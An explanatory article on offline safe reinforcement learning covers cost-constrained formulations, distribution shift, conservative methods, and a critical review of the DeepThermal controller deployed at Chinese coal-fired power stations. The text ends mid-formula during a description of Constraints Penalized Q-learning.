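# Learning safety-critical controllers from recorded data: offline reinforcement learning and its path to deployment

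## Why learn a controller from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning is a machine learning method that trains a controller on a fixed set of recorded data, without letting it act on the real system during training. A controller is anything that observes a system and decides what to do next, such as software that adjusts the heating of a distillation column or a rule for setting the dose of a drug. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Errors are harmless in a game like Go, where this method has produced programs that beat professional players, but in a chemical plant or a hospital they can damage equipment or harm patients. Researchers have therefore turned to data that operators and clinicians have already recorded. Offline safe reinforcement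 learning adds explicit safety limits to the task.

### The task as a formula

A controller's policy, π, is a rule that takes the observed state of the system (temperatures, flows, a patient's blood pressure) and picks an action, or assigns a probability to each possible action. The system then moves to a new state and yields a reward, and the policy chooses again. This loop is a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A trajectory, τ, is one run from start to finish, and its return, R(τ), is the sum of its rewards.

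Safety enters as a second number. Each step also carries a cost, which is positive when the system violates a safety limit or comes close to one. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which credits the framework to Altman's work of the 1990s, gives two typical choices: a simple flag that marks unsafe states, or a quantity that varies smoothly with the distance to the boundary. Adding up the costs along a trajectory gives C(τ). The constrained Markov decision process, as Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state it for the offline case, is then the problem

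maximise E[R(τ)] over all policies π, subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

where E stands for the average over the trajectories that the policy would produce, and κ, the cost limit, is the largest average total cost that the policy may incur. Some versions multiply later rewards and costs by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, so that distant events count for less.

The limit applies to the average cost across runs. Suppose the cost counts minutes above a safe temperature and κ is 10. A policy that overheats the vessel for ten minutes in every run satisfies the constraint. So does a policy with ninety-nine runs without overheating and one run that overheats the vessel for 1,000 minutes, because the average is still 10. Better training would not prevent this. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that individual trajectories can violate the limit even when the policy is the exact optimum of the constrained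 problem.

Many of the limits that engineers care about must hold at every step, not just on average. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of such limits, give the examples of a car that must not collide and a robot that may let go of a glass only over a stable surface. Their formulation requires the cost of every single transition to stay below a threshold w, so a thousand safe trips cannot offset one collision. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an intermediate option, the probabilistic constraint, which requires the chance that the total cost exceeds some threshold to stay below a small number. This limits how often bad runs happen but not how bad they are, so the policy with one disastrous run in a hundred would satisfy a two per cent limit.

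*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a soft constraint, which limits average cost to κ, becomes a hard one when κ is set to the lowest possible cost, usually zero. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if every cost is zero. But where the cost also marks mere closeness to a boundary, a limit of zero may rule out every useful policy. Most work keeps a positive κ, partly for convenience, since expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return and the same techniques can estimate both.

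### The argument for records

Standard reinforcement learning is online, meaning the program repeatedly acts with its latest policy and uses the results to update it. Early in training, that policy is bad but still controls the system. In *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation*, Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2022) observe that an untrained agent running a chemical plant constantly meets unfamiliar situations and may push the plant into an unexpected state. A bad policy is even less acceptable in medicine. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial that set out the field, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write that using a partially trained policy on patients "would be out of the question".

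The usual way around this is to train the controller in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm. Kubosawa and colleagues do so, which is reasonable in their industry because chemical plants already use dynamic simulators, built from differential equations for the physics, to train operators for start-up, shutdown and faults. But someone has to build the simulator and keep it faithful to the plant, and a particular patient's response to a drug is much harder to model than the behaviour of methanol and water in a distillation column. Levine and colleagues see the popularity of simulators in robotics and driving as a sign that learning from existing data does not yet work well enough. If it did, they argue, engineers could in many cases avoid designing high-fidelity simulators by hand.

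Modern chemical plants already store operating data automatically in a database, called the "historian", connected to their control systems. Hospitals hold treatment histories in which the recorded actions are the physicians' decisions. People or existing controllers took the recorded actions during ordinary work, so learning from the records adds no new risk.

Kubosawa and colleagues favour simulators in their own setting, because estimators built only from recorded measurements can be very inaccurate in situations missing from the records, whereas a simulator based on physical law can still provide some information about those situations. Learning from records is therefore more attractive where the physics is hard to model and the recorded operation has been varied. The case for it is weak where a good simulator exists and the plant has run at one steady setting for years.

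Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of data, was earlier called "batch reinforcement learning". In their 2020 tutorial, Levine and colleagues trace it to work by Ernst and colleagues in 2005 and others of that time. One method from that period, fitted Q-iteration, repeatedly fits an estimate of long-run reward to recorded transitions (state, action, reward, next state) until the estimate settles. Levine and colleagues prefer "offline" because "batch" has other meanings in machine learning, and they separate three settings that earlier usage had blurred. In online learning, the policy learns from data it has just collected itself. Off-policy learning also reuses data from earlier policies, but typically continues to collect more. Offline learning collects no new data. Whatever produced the recorded actions, such as operators, clinicians or an existing controller,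 is called the behaviour policy, and it may be unknown.

Controllers learned in this way have since reached coal-fired power stations and a data centre. Still, offline training removes only the danger of the training period. The first use on the real system is still a test, because nobody has yet seen the policy act there. Levine and colleagues concede that even a fully trained policy is difficult for clinicians to try on a patient. Engineers can use off-policy evaluation to estimate the result beforehand from the old records, but the estimates become unusable when the new policy differs too much from the behaviour policy, and a policy expected to bring a large improvement usually differs a lot.

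### Distribution shift

The simplest way to learn a controller from recorded data is to copy the recorded actions. Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded state, without estimating the action's consequences. Levine and colleagues analyse a favourable case, in which every recorded state is labelled with the best possible action and the trained policy errs with probability ε on states like those in the data. Over H steps, the best general bound on the expected number of mistakes still grows as H²ε. If the policy could instead gather states by acting and receive correct labels for them, the bound would grow only as Hε.

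With an error rate ε of one per cent and a run of H = 100 steps, the bound Hε is one mistake and the bound H²ε is 100, or a mistake at every step. These are worst-case bounds, and a cloned policy may do far better. The bounds differ because a single mistake can take the system into a state that the data do not contain. The one per cent error rate does not apply there, so the next action may also be wrong, and the policy may never return to the states in the data. The Hε bound cannot be obtained offline because it depends on running the policy.

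This is distribution shift, the gap between the situations and actions in the data and those the new policy brings about. A cloned policy causes it by accident, but a policy meant to improve on the records has to cause it on purpose, because it can only do better than the operators by acting differently. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, whereas most machine learning assumes that new cases will resemble the training set.

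Most offline reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, a learned estimate of the future reward or cost that follows an action. The critic is usually a neural network, and it returns a number for any action, even one that nobody ever took. For example, in state B of some plant, operators always took the same action. Its true future cost is 2, and the critic estimates this correctly because it has plenty of examples. Another action was available that no operator ever tried. Its true cost is 6, but the critic has no data on it and happens to estimate 1. A learner that minimizes estimated cost therefore picks the untried action. If the cost limit is 3, the policy appears to satisfy it, but in service it will incur a cost of 6, twice the limit.

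If the critic had instead underestimated the untried action at 9, the learner would not have chosen it, and the error would have had no effect. Even if the critic overestimates and underestimates equally often, searching for the action with the highest estimate favors overestimated actions. The more untried actions there are, the more overestimates the search can find.

The mistake does not stay in state B either. Critics learn by bootstrapping: the estimate for an action is the immediate cost plus the critic's own estimate for the next state. For cost the rule reads

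Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where Q is the critic, s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the current policy would choose there (strictly, the rule averages over the possible next states and actions). Now let another state, A, come before B. In A the operators used two actions, and the records cover both. One avoids B and has a total cost of 2.5. The other costs 1 and leads to B. Without discounting, the estimates come out as follows.

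| State and action | In the records | True total cost | Critic's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, usual action | yes | 2 | 2 |
| B, untried action | no | 6 | 1 |
| A, avoid B | yes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A, go on to B | yes | 3 with the usual action in B, 7 with the untried one | 2 |

The right decision in A is to avoid B, because that costs 2.5 and going through B costs 3. The learner estimates the cost through B as 1 + 1 = 2, so it takes that route and incurs a cost of 7. The recorded data covers every action in A well, but the decision there is still wrong because the critic's error at B carries over into its estimate for A. The error then spreads to states that lead to A. In online learning, the policy would soon try the underestimated action on the plant and observe its cost of 6, which would correct the critic. Offline, the policy can't try the action, so the error remains.

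Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave the first clear demonstration that this happens in practice, and called the effect extrapolation error. Their main tests used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward, and DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together. DDPG is "off-policy", so in principle it can learn from data collected by any policy. They trained it offline on three datasets. One held a million steps of another DDPG agent's experience, with a lot of random noise added to that agent's actions for variety. Another held a million steps from a fully trained expert.

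The second experiment is the most telling. Two agents learned side by side with the same algorithm and the same data, but only one of them acted to produce that data. The other did much worse in every trial. A lack of good examples cannot explain the gap, because the first agent learned well from the same examples. Only the first agent, however, could test its mistaken choices by acting on them. In the other two experiments, the offline agent also did much worse than the agent that produced the data. Even when given expert data, it soon began to choose actions that the expert never took, based on optimistic value estimates, and failed to learn the task. The critic's value estimates were unstable or diverged in all three experiments.

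Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated hopper is a small problem next to a power station, and they expect the real case to be harder. More training does not help. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on another simulated robot in which performance rises and then collapses as training continues. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the collapse, which suggests that this is not ordinary overfitting.

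The harm the shift does depends on coverage, meaning how much of the relevant range of states and actions the dataset contains. The 2020 tutorial assumes that coverage is adequate, and says in a footnote that its authors know of no useful condition under which a dataset would guarantee a near-optimal policy. Bai and colleagues quantify part of the problem for policies that take a requested return and a requested total cost as inputs. They bound the gap between what a user requests and what the policy delivers. The bound contains the term 1/α, where α is the minimum probability that the behaviour policy produces the requested combination. For a request for high return at low cost, the term is 10 if one recorded run in ten achieved both, but 1,000 if only one in a thousand did, in which case the bound guarantees very little.

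Competent operators avoid dangerous states, so the records of a well-run plant contain few of them, and a cost critic has the least data where its errors matter most. Discarding the unsafe runs makes this worse, because it removes examples from which the critic could learn to recognise dangerous states. Bai and colleagues note that filtering a dataset for safe behaviour can reduce its coverage and lead to overcautious policies.

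### Staying near the data, and pessimism

Two general remedies have come out of this work. One restricts what the policy may do, the other changes what the critic estimates.

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed the first, BCQ, together with their diagnosis. In BCQ, a generative model learns which actions the behaviour policy tends to take in a given state and proposes several like them. A second network may adjust these within a small range, and the critic chooses the best of the adjusted proposals. The generative model would not propose the untried action in state B, so it would never reach the critic. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for systems with finitely many states and no randomness, the tabular version of BCQ does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the data, but real plants and patients meet neither condition. A follow-up, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement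 Learning Algorithms* (2019), found that when all the data came from a single behaviour policy, the offline algorithms of the time also failed to outperform that policy.

Staying close to the behaviour policy has a drawback, since that policy may be poor. How closeness is measured also matters. Levine and colleagues consider data from a policy that acts entirely at random. Such data are excellent for learning because they include every action. A rule that keeps the new policy's probabilities close to the old ones would force it to keep acting largely at random, but if the rule only forbids actions absent from the data, the new policy can always take the best recorded action. The second rule is clearly better in this example, though it is harder to apply when actions are continuous, such as valve positions, because no exact action ever occurs twice and somebody has to decide what counts as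 absent.

Pessimism leaves the policy free and corrects the critic: where the data are thin, it assumes the worse of the values that are consistent with them. One way is to train several critics and mark an action down when they disagree. The best-known method, conservative Q-learning, does without a measure of uncertainty. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the quantity that the critic minimises in training:

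α · (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over recorded actions) + ½ · (average squared bootstrapping error)

Here Q estimates future reward, and α (unrelated to the coverage term above) sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is ordinary critic training. The first term lowers the values of actions the current policy favours and raises the values of actions in the data. These effects cancel when the policy favours recorded actions, but when it favours an action that nobody took, only the downward push remains, and the action's value falls until the policy no longer favours it. Kumar and colleagues report that the penalty can be added to existing algorithms in fewer than twenty lines of code, and that on many benchmark tasks the resulting method achieved two to five times the return of earlier offline methods. On several datasets of human behaviour, it was the only method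 they tested that beat simple cloning.

When a critic estimates cost, pessimism means raising the estimate instead of lowering it. In the example, adding 3 to the estimate for the untried action raises it from 1 to 4, which is still well below the true cost of 6 but above the 2 for the usual action. The learner therefore keeps to the usual action in B, and the estimated cost of going there from A returns to 3. The correction only has to be large enough to restore the ranking of the two actions, even if the estimate remains inaccurate.

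Kumar and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the critic's value for the policy in each recorded state does not exceed the true value. This holds only if the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the sampling error in the data, and larger datasets need a weaker penalty. The basic proof treats the critic as an exact table and assumes, for simplicity, that the recorded behaviour gives every action some probability in every recorded state. An action that nobody ever took, which was the source of the problem described above, violates that assumption. Extensions cover linear critics and, under a theoretical model of how they train, neural networks. The guarantee applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the critic may still overestimate the value of a single action. The penalty applies only to states in the dataset, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the policy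 may meet different states in use.

Pessimism can also go too far. An untried action with a true cost of 1 gets the same penalty as the dangerous one, so the learner never chooses it. Kim and Oh (2026) try to reduce this loss in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They train the critic on stretches of several recorded steps rather than single transitions, which pulls its values towards those of the behaviour policy and reduces the need for a heavy penalty. They claim performance at least equal to that of the behaviour policy and a near-optimality guarantee that earlier conservative methods lacked, and they report consistent gains on D4RL, a public benchmark for offline learning. An operator who already has a working controller needs, at a minimum, a learned one that does no worse, and the field took some years to achieve this even on benchmarks.

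## Coal-fired power stations: the DeepThermal system

A group at JD, a Chinese online retailer with a large technology business, trained a controller on the logs of coal-fired power stations when most researchers were still testing offline methods on simulated robots. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) report in *DeepThermal* that they deployed it in four large stations in China. To their knowledge, it was the first offline reinforcement learning system used for mission-critical control. The policy recommends settings on a screen, and the operators make the changes.

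### The boiler and its records

A coal-fired unit grinds coal to powder, burns it in a furnace and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. Powder and air enter the furnace through 20 to 48 openings, and the air valve at each one needs a precise setting so that a large fireball forms in the middle and the coal burns completely. The furnace must also stay at negative pressure and the steam within its temperature and pressure limits, while the output must match demand.

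Most modern units already reach a combustion efficiency of 90 to 94 per cent. Zhan and colleagues estimate that another half a per cent on a 600-megawatt (MW) unit would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. Improvement is difficult because 70 to 100 main control variables affect combustion, and conventional optimisers usually deal with one subsystem at a time. Model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead using an explicit model of the process, often needs too much computation for a system this large. Most stations therefore still depend heavily on their operators' experience.

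DeepThermal models the task as a constrained Markov decision process. The state consists of sensor readings and the chemistry of the coal, and the actions are adjustments to valves and baffles. The reward at each step is 0.8 times the combustion efficiency plus 0.2 times the reduction in nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are air pollutants. Costs become positive when the load, the furnace pressure or a temperature breaks its limit. Because NOx is part of the reward rather than a constraint, the policy may increase emissions to gain efficiency, even though a station has to keep its pollutants below a limit.

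For each station, the group used one to two years of logs and left out older data because equipment wears and changes. The raw data came from more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables. After merging sensors that measure similar things and controls that work in the same way, they had 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions, sampled every 20 to 30 seconds. This typically gave one to two million records. Fujimoto and colleagues also used a million steps in their Hopper experiments, but Hopper has only three motors. With 30 or more actions, the same number of records covers far less of the possible combinations of actions, especially since operators tend to repeat the same few strategies.

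### A simulator learned from the logs

BCQ and conservative Q-learning learn a policy from the recorded transitions alone. Model-based offline learning first uses those records to train a model of the system, then trains the policy in that model. Zhan and colleagues chose the model-based approach because they doubted that one or two years of data would be enough to find the best strategy and wanted the policy to go beyond the operators' habits. Unlike the physics-based simulators of Kubosawa and colleagues, their learned model is likely to be wrong in the same untried situations as a critic would be.

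The simulator predicts the next state, the reward and the cost from the current state and action. It is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. Sensors cannot capture everything in the hottest parts of the unit, and the memory of earlier readings helps fill the gaps. The network's structure follows the physical process. One block predicts the grinding stage from the mill settings, the coal chemistry and the outside temperature. Its memory feeds a second block for the furnace, and that block's memory feeds a third for the steam. A change at a mill can therefore affect the predicted steam temperature only through the furnace block.

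Errors build up when a simulator has to continue from its own predictions. During training, the group therefore replaced some of the true readings with the network's own predictions, so that it would learn to predict from imperfect inputs. They also added random noise to the inputs and gradually reduced it. The network takes the past 20 steps as input (roughly seven to ten minutes at the group's sampling rate) and predicts the next 10 (roughly three to five minutes).

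### Sorting the simulated experience

The learning algorithm, MORE ("model-based offline RL with restrictive exploration"), first trains the policy and the critics on real data. Then, at each training step, it draws a batch of real records, starts the simulator from them and lets the current policy act for a few steps. The simulated transitions go through two filters before the policy learns from them.

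The first filter measures sensitivity. The algorithm adds small random disturbances to the state and action, runs the simulator on each disturbed copy and calculates how much the predictions vary. If a tiny change in a valve position makes the predicted furnace pressure jump, the simulator is probably unreliable at that point, and the algorithm discards the transition. It sets the threshold from the real records. At a setting of 70 per cent, for example, it keeps only simulated transitions whose sensitivity is below the 70th percentile for the real records.

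A network can also be smoothly wrong far from its data, and a sensitivity test would miss that. The second filter therefore estimates data density, or how common a given combination of state and action is in the logs. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the recorded combinations and gives an approximate log-probability for any new one. Transitions above a density threshold keep their simulated reward. Those below it stay in the training data with a reduced reward:

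r ← r / (1 + b · max(0, d₀ − d))

Here d is the density estimate, d₀ the threshold and b the strength of the penalty. With b = 5, the value used in the group's benchmark tests, a transition that falls 0.2 below the threshold loses half its reward and one that falls 0.6 below loses three quarters. The division works as a penalty only because the reward is always positive in this setting. Earlier model-based methods penalised every simulated transition. MORE does not penalise those that resemble the data, so the policy can make more use of the simulator where it is likely to be right.

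Zhan and colleagues tried different filter thresholds on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. Lenient thresholds worked better with varied data, from which the simulator had learned well, while stricter ones worked better with data from a single half-trained policy. The researchers could only find this out by running the finished policies on the robot, which at a power station would mean a series of experiments on the boiler. For the stations, they list network sizes and learning rates but not the filter thresholds.

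### A price on cost

MORE trains two critics for reward and uses the lower of their estimates, which is a form of pessimism. A separate critic estimates future cost. The algorithm combines them with a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on cost. The policy learns to maximise the average of

Q_reward − λ · (Q_cost − κ)

where κ is the cost limit. After each update of the policy, the algorithm also updates the price:

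λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average Q_cost − κ))

where η is a small step size. When the estimated cost is above the limit, the price rises and the next policy update puts more weight on avoiding cost. When the estimate is below the limit, the price falls, though never below zero.

Suppose the cost limit κ is 10, the step size η is 0.1 and the penalty weight λ is 0.5. If the cost critic estimates an average cost of 12, λ rises to 0.7. An action that adds 1.2 to the expected reward and 2 to the expected cost had a net gain of 0.2 at the old λ (1.2 − 0.5 × 2). At the new λ it has a net loss of 0.2 (1.2 − 0.7 × 2), so the policy moves away from it. If the estimated cost then falls to 7, λ drops to 0.4. Ideally, λ settles at a value where the estimated cost equals the limit, so nobody has to choose the penalty weight in advance.

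The update to the Lagrange multiplier depends entirely on the critic's cost estimate, because there is no boiler to measure during training. If the true cost is 12, the critic estimates 8 and the limit lies between them, the multiplier falls even though the policy is over its limit. MORE has little protection against this. Zhan and colleagues avoid taking the lower of two cost estimates, since that could understate the danger, but they don't take the higher one either. The density penalty helps indirectly by reducing the reward of unfamiliar transitions, which makes unfamiliar actions less attractive, but it leaves their simulated cost unchanged. Constraints Penalized Q-learning, a 2022 method by Xu, Zhan and Zhu from the same group, raises doubtful cost estimates.

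Even with an accurate critic, the multiplier controls only an average, whereas furnace pressure must surely stay within its limit at every step. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) places Lagrangian methods among those that encourage a policy to respect a limit but cannot guarantee that it will. The February 2021 *DeepThermal* preprint by Zhan and colleagues lists strict constraint satisfaction among the unsolved problems.

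DeepThermal also combines its safety limits into a single cost, a weighted sum with weights chosen by experts, and one multiplier controls the total. If the pressure and temperature limits have equal weight, the policy can break the pressure limit more often and the temperature limit correspondingly less without changing the total. Giving each quantity its own limit and multiplier would prevent this. The group published neither the weights nor the cost limit used in the stations, so outsiders can't tell how strict the constraint was.

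### Six tests in two control rooms

The control-room screen shows the current setting of each control variable above the recommended one. It marks large differences in red and medium ones in yellow. Operators type in information that the sensors cannot supply, such as the coal chemistry. The group matched the layout to each station's existing control system so that operators could find the corresponding controls quickly.

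Colour-coding makes the advice easy to follow, but it also marks the largest departures from current practice as the most urgent corrections, and some of these may have the least data behind them. The operator is the safeguard, and has to recognise a bad recommendation without being told how much data supports it.

Because boilers change slowly as equipment wears, Zhan and colleagues planned to collect new logs and retrain the policy every few months. Retraining could also correct some of the errors left by offline learning, because the new logs would record what happened when operators followed the policy's recommendations. Zhan and colleagues report no results from such retraining.

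The researchers report field tests at two stations, Nanning in southern China and Langfang near Beijing. In each test, operators adjusted the boiler according to the system's recommendations, and the researchers compared the readings with those at the start.

| Station | Load | Length of test | Largest gain in efficiency (percentage points) | NOx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nanning | 270 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.52 | relatively stable |
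| Nanning | 290 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.31 | relatively stable |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.48 | relatively stable |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 79 minutes | 0.65 | fell from 128 to 119 mg/Nm³ |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 63 minutes | 0.56 | relatively stable |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 125 minutes | 0.51 | no figure in the text |

In the 200 MW test, efficiency rose from 93.34 to 93.99 per cent in about an hour, and the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1 °C, so less heat was escaping. In the 300 MW test, the unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56 to 0.38 per cent. "Relatively stable" is a loose description of NOx at Nanning. The plots there run from 480 to 640 mg/Nm³ (milligrams per cubic metre of gas under standard conditions), so a change of 10 mg/Nm³, as in the 200 MW test at Langfang, would hardly be visible.

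### How much the tests can show

Results improved in all six tests, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is much less certain, because none of the tests had a control, such as a similar hour in which the operators worked without advice. Coal quality and other conditions can change within an hour. Operators who spend that hour adjusting the boiler while researchers watch may also do better than usual, even without advice from a policy.

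Reporting the largest gain makes the results look better than an average would. Suppose efficiency fluctuates by 0.2 points around a constant level, and a test begins at that level. At some point in the next hour, efficiency will probably read close to 0.2 points higher, even if the advice has no effect. Fluctuation of that size wouldn't explain a gain of 0.65, but it could account for much of the 0.31 at Nanning. A few weeks of alternating between periods with and without the advice, at the same load, and comparing the averages would have given a far better estimate.

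Zhan and colleagues regard the falls in exhaust temperature, flue-gas oxygen and unburnt carbon as clear evidence of better combustion. This evidence may be less independent than it appears, because engineers commonly calculate boiler efficiency from the same quantities. According to the text, the 200 MW test ran from 14:36 to 15:55, but the time axis of its plot in the February preprint is labelled from 13:20 to 14:30. The group says it ran experiments at all four stations but gives figures for only two.

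Better combustion control, whatever the method, could plausibly raise efficiency by about half a point. In a notice of nominations for Tianjin's science and technology awards, Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2025) claims a gain of at least 0.5 per cent for a different system at another station of the same power company. That system measures the temperature throughout the furnace and adjusts combustion accordingly. The figure comes from the nominators, so it is no better verified than JD's. Still, stations have other ways to pursue a gain of this size, and the DeepThermal tests included no rival method.

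There is less evidence on safety. Zhan and colleagues state that all four stations operated safely and that industry experts approved the projects at acceptance. They do not report how often furnace pressure, temperatures or load went outside their limits, with or without the system, or how often operators rejected a recommendation. The reported results therefore don't rule out that operators ignored a few dangerous recommendations, which a policy connected directly to the valves would have carried out.

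The group tested the constraint itself only on HalfCheetah, where MORE kept the total torque the robot applied below limits of 30, 40 and 50. Torque is easy to learn because it can be read directly from the action and every record contains an example of it. In a boiler, the constrained quantities depend on how the furnace responds, and the violations that matter most are rare in the logs.

In the other benchmark tests, which had no safety limits, MORE beat behaviour cloning on all six D4RL datasets and had the highest score on two. The published paper reports these scores as averages over five random seeds (separate training runs), but the February preprint reports identical scores as averages over three. Two more runs would almost certainly have changed at least some of the averages, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

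The figures for the simulator's accuracy have a more serious problem. Zhan and colleagues compare the simulator with other forecasting methods using the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE). The MAE is the average size of the errors. The RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight. For errors of 1 and 3, the MAE is 2 and the RMSE is about 2.24. The RMSE can never be smaller than the MAE for the same set of errors.

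| Forecasting method | RMSE, preprint | MAE, preprint | RMSE, published | MAE, published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARIMA (a classical statistical method) | 0.00305 | 0.0266 | 0.305 | 0.266 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.00197 | 0.0265 | 0.197 | 0.265 |
| Plain neural network | 0.00205 | 0.0273 | 0.0205 | 0.0273 |
| Standard recurrent network | 0.00169 | 0.0250 | 0.00169 | 0.0250 |
| DeepThermal's simulator | 0.000654 | 0.0155 | 0.000654 | 0.00155 |

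In the preprint, every RMSE is smaller than the MAE beside it, which is mathematically impossible. The published version has the same problem for every method except ARIMA. The digits are the same in both versions, but several decimal points have moved. The RMSE column may actually contain mean squared errors, which would make both tables mathematically possible but would not explain the moved decimal points. Those changes greatly affect DeepThermal's reported advantage. By MAE, its simulator is 38 per cent more accurate than the standard recurrent network in the preprint and sixteen times as accurate in the published paper.

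The simulator ranks first on both measures in both versions, so the ranking may well be right even if the margins are not. Even a low error on logged data would not show that the simulator is accurate for actions the operators rarely took.

### Reports from the company and later work

JD's statements add dates and claims but few measurements. Liu (2020) writes in *JDD Leaders Series*, a company profile published that August, that JD launched the product in 2019 and that it was in use at Nanning and Langfang. She writes that it can save a 600 MW unit 3,600 tons of coal and nearly 90,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year. The carbon dioxide figure is too high for that much coal, because burning even 3,600 tons of pure carbon would release only about 13,200 tons of carbon dioxide. A misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy.

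In December 2020, five months after the tests at Langfang, JD won a contract there. Yang (2020) announced it for the company in *JD iCity to Digitalize One More Thermal Power Plant with AI*, and Ding (2020) reported it for the news outlet Caixin in *Can JD.com's AI Make Chinese Cities 'Smarter' and Reduce Pollution?*, relying on JD's statement. Neither source gives operating results. The contract is some evidence in the system's favour, because it suggests that the station's owner thought the system worth paying for. Neither JD nor the power companies appear to have published figures from longer operation since then.

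Yang also presents the system as a way for stations to rely less on high-level experts. This conflicts with advisory use, which is safe only if the operator knows enough to reject bad advice. A station that replaced its most experienced operators with DeepThermal would remove the main check on the policy.

Other groups have continued to work on learned boiler control, often with narrower aims. In *A Data-driven Multi-Step Temporal Difference Pretraining Framework of DeepQ-Network*, Pu, Wu and colleagues first train a combustion controller on historical data so that it needs less trial and error on the real boiler. Zhan and colleagues set out to avoid that trial and error altogether. *A synergetic control framework for pulverizing systems of coal-fired power plants* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a form of model predictive control to control only the coal mills. Zhan later worked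 on data centres, and *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a policy that controls the cooling equipment without an operator in between.

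## Four ways to learn a limit from a fixed dataset

Researchers first tried adding a Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable penalty weight that DeepThermal uses, to offline methods. Almost any offline method, including BCQ, can take one, but the approach often fails even in simulation. Attempts to improve on it have produced four families of algorithms.

An invented example shows how the four methods differ. A vehicle comes up behind a lorry parked half in its lane, and the dataset records ten earlier approaches to the lorry. Reward measures progress, cost counts the time steps spent within a metre of the lorry, and the cost limit κ is 3.

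| Manoeuvre | Records | Reward | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop and wait | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wide pass, using the next lane | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Close pass | 8 | 9 | 2 in four records, 6 in the other four |
| Pass on the verge | 0 | 10 | 12 |

In four of the close passes, the road stayed clear and the cost was 2. In the other four, oncoming traffic that was not visible at the start forced the vehicle to slow down beside the lorry, which raised the cost to 6. A close pass therefore costs 4 on average. Nobody has ever driven round on the verge, so the critic has no data on that option and happens to estimate its cost as 1.

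### Why a multiplier is not enough

An offline learner constrained only by a multiplier would drive onto the verge. That manoeuvre has the highest reward and an estimated cost well below the limit, so the multiplier falls to zero and no longer penalises the policy for cost.

The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the records, but this can conflict with the limit. The ten recorded manoeuvres have an average cost of 3.3, so a policy that reproduced them would break the limit. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy may be unable to meet both requirements when some of the data come from unsafe behaviour. They tested this with BEAR, an offline method that limits the distance between the policy and the records. They used one multiplier for that distance and another for cost, and the two rose alternately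 until the reward had little influence. BCQ with a multiplier did better, but its performance oscillated during training. Discarding the unsafe records would remove the conflict, but those records often have high rewards, and a good policy may need to combine parts of safe and unsafe runs.

Cost estimates also have to be more accurate than reward estimates. If a critic overestimates every reward by 1, the best action stays the same. But *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains that the multiplier compares cost with a fixed number. Underestimating every cost by 1 therefore makes the close pass appear to satisfy the limit.

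Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) add in *COptiDICE* that training can be very unstable because the critic, the policy and the multiplier all learn at once, each from the others' current output. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for methods that limit average cost, choosing a lower limit raised the final cost in some experiments.

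### Treating unrecorded actions as unsafe

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), by Xu and colleagues, raises the cost critic's estimates for unrecorded actions until those actions look unsafe. It does not require the policy to stay close to the recorded data.

First, a variational autoencoder, the kind of network that DeepThermal uses to judge how common an action is, learns what the recorded actions look like in each state. The cost critic then minimises

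(average squared bootstrapping error) − α · (average Q_c over unfamiliar actions)

where Q_c is the estimated future cost and α sets the strength of the correction. At each training step, the algorithm draws several actions from the current policy, and the autoencoder flags those that do not resemble the records. The second term raises the estimated cost of the flagged actions only. Conservative Q-learning pushes on everything the policy proposes. Doing that with cost would also penalise recorded actions that the policy was right to choose. CPQ increases α until the flagged actions have an average estimated cost of 1.5 times the limit.

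The reward critic then learns only through actions that appear to be within the limit:

Q_r(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · 1[Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ κ] · Q_r(s′, a′)

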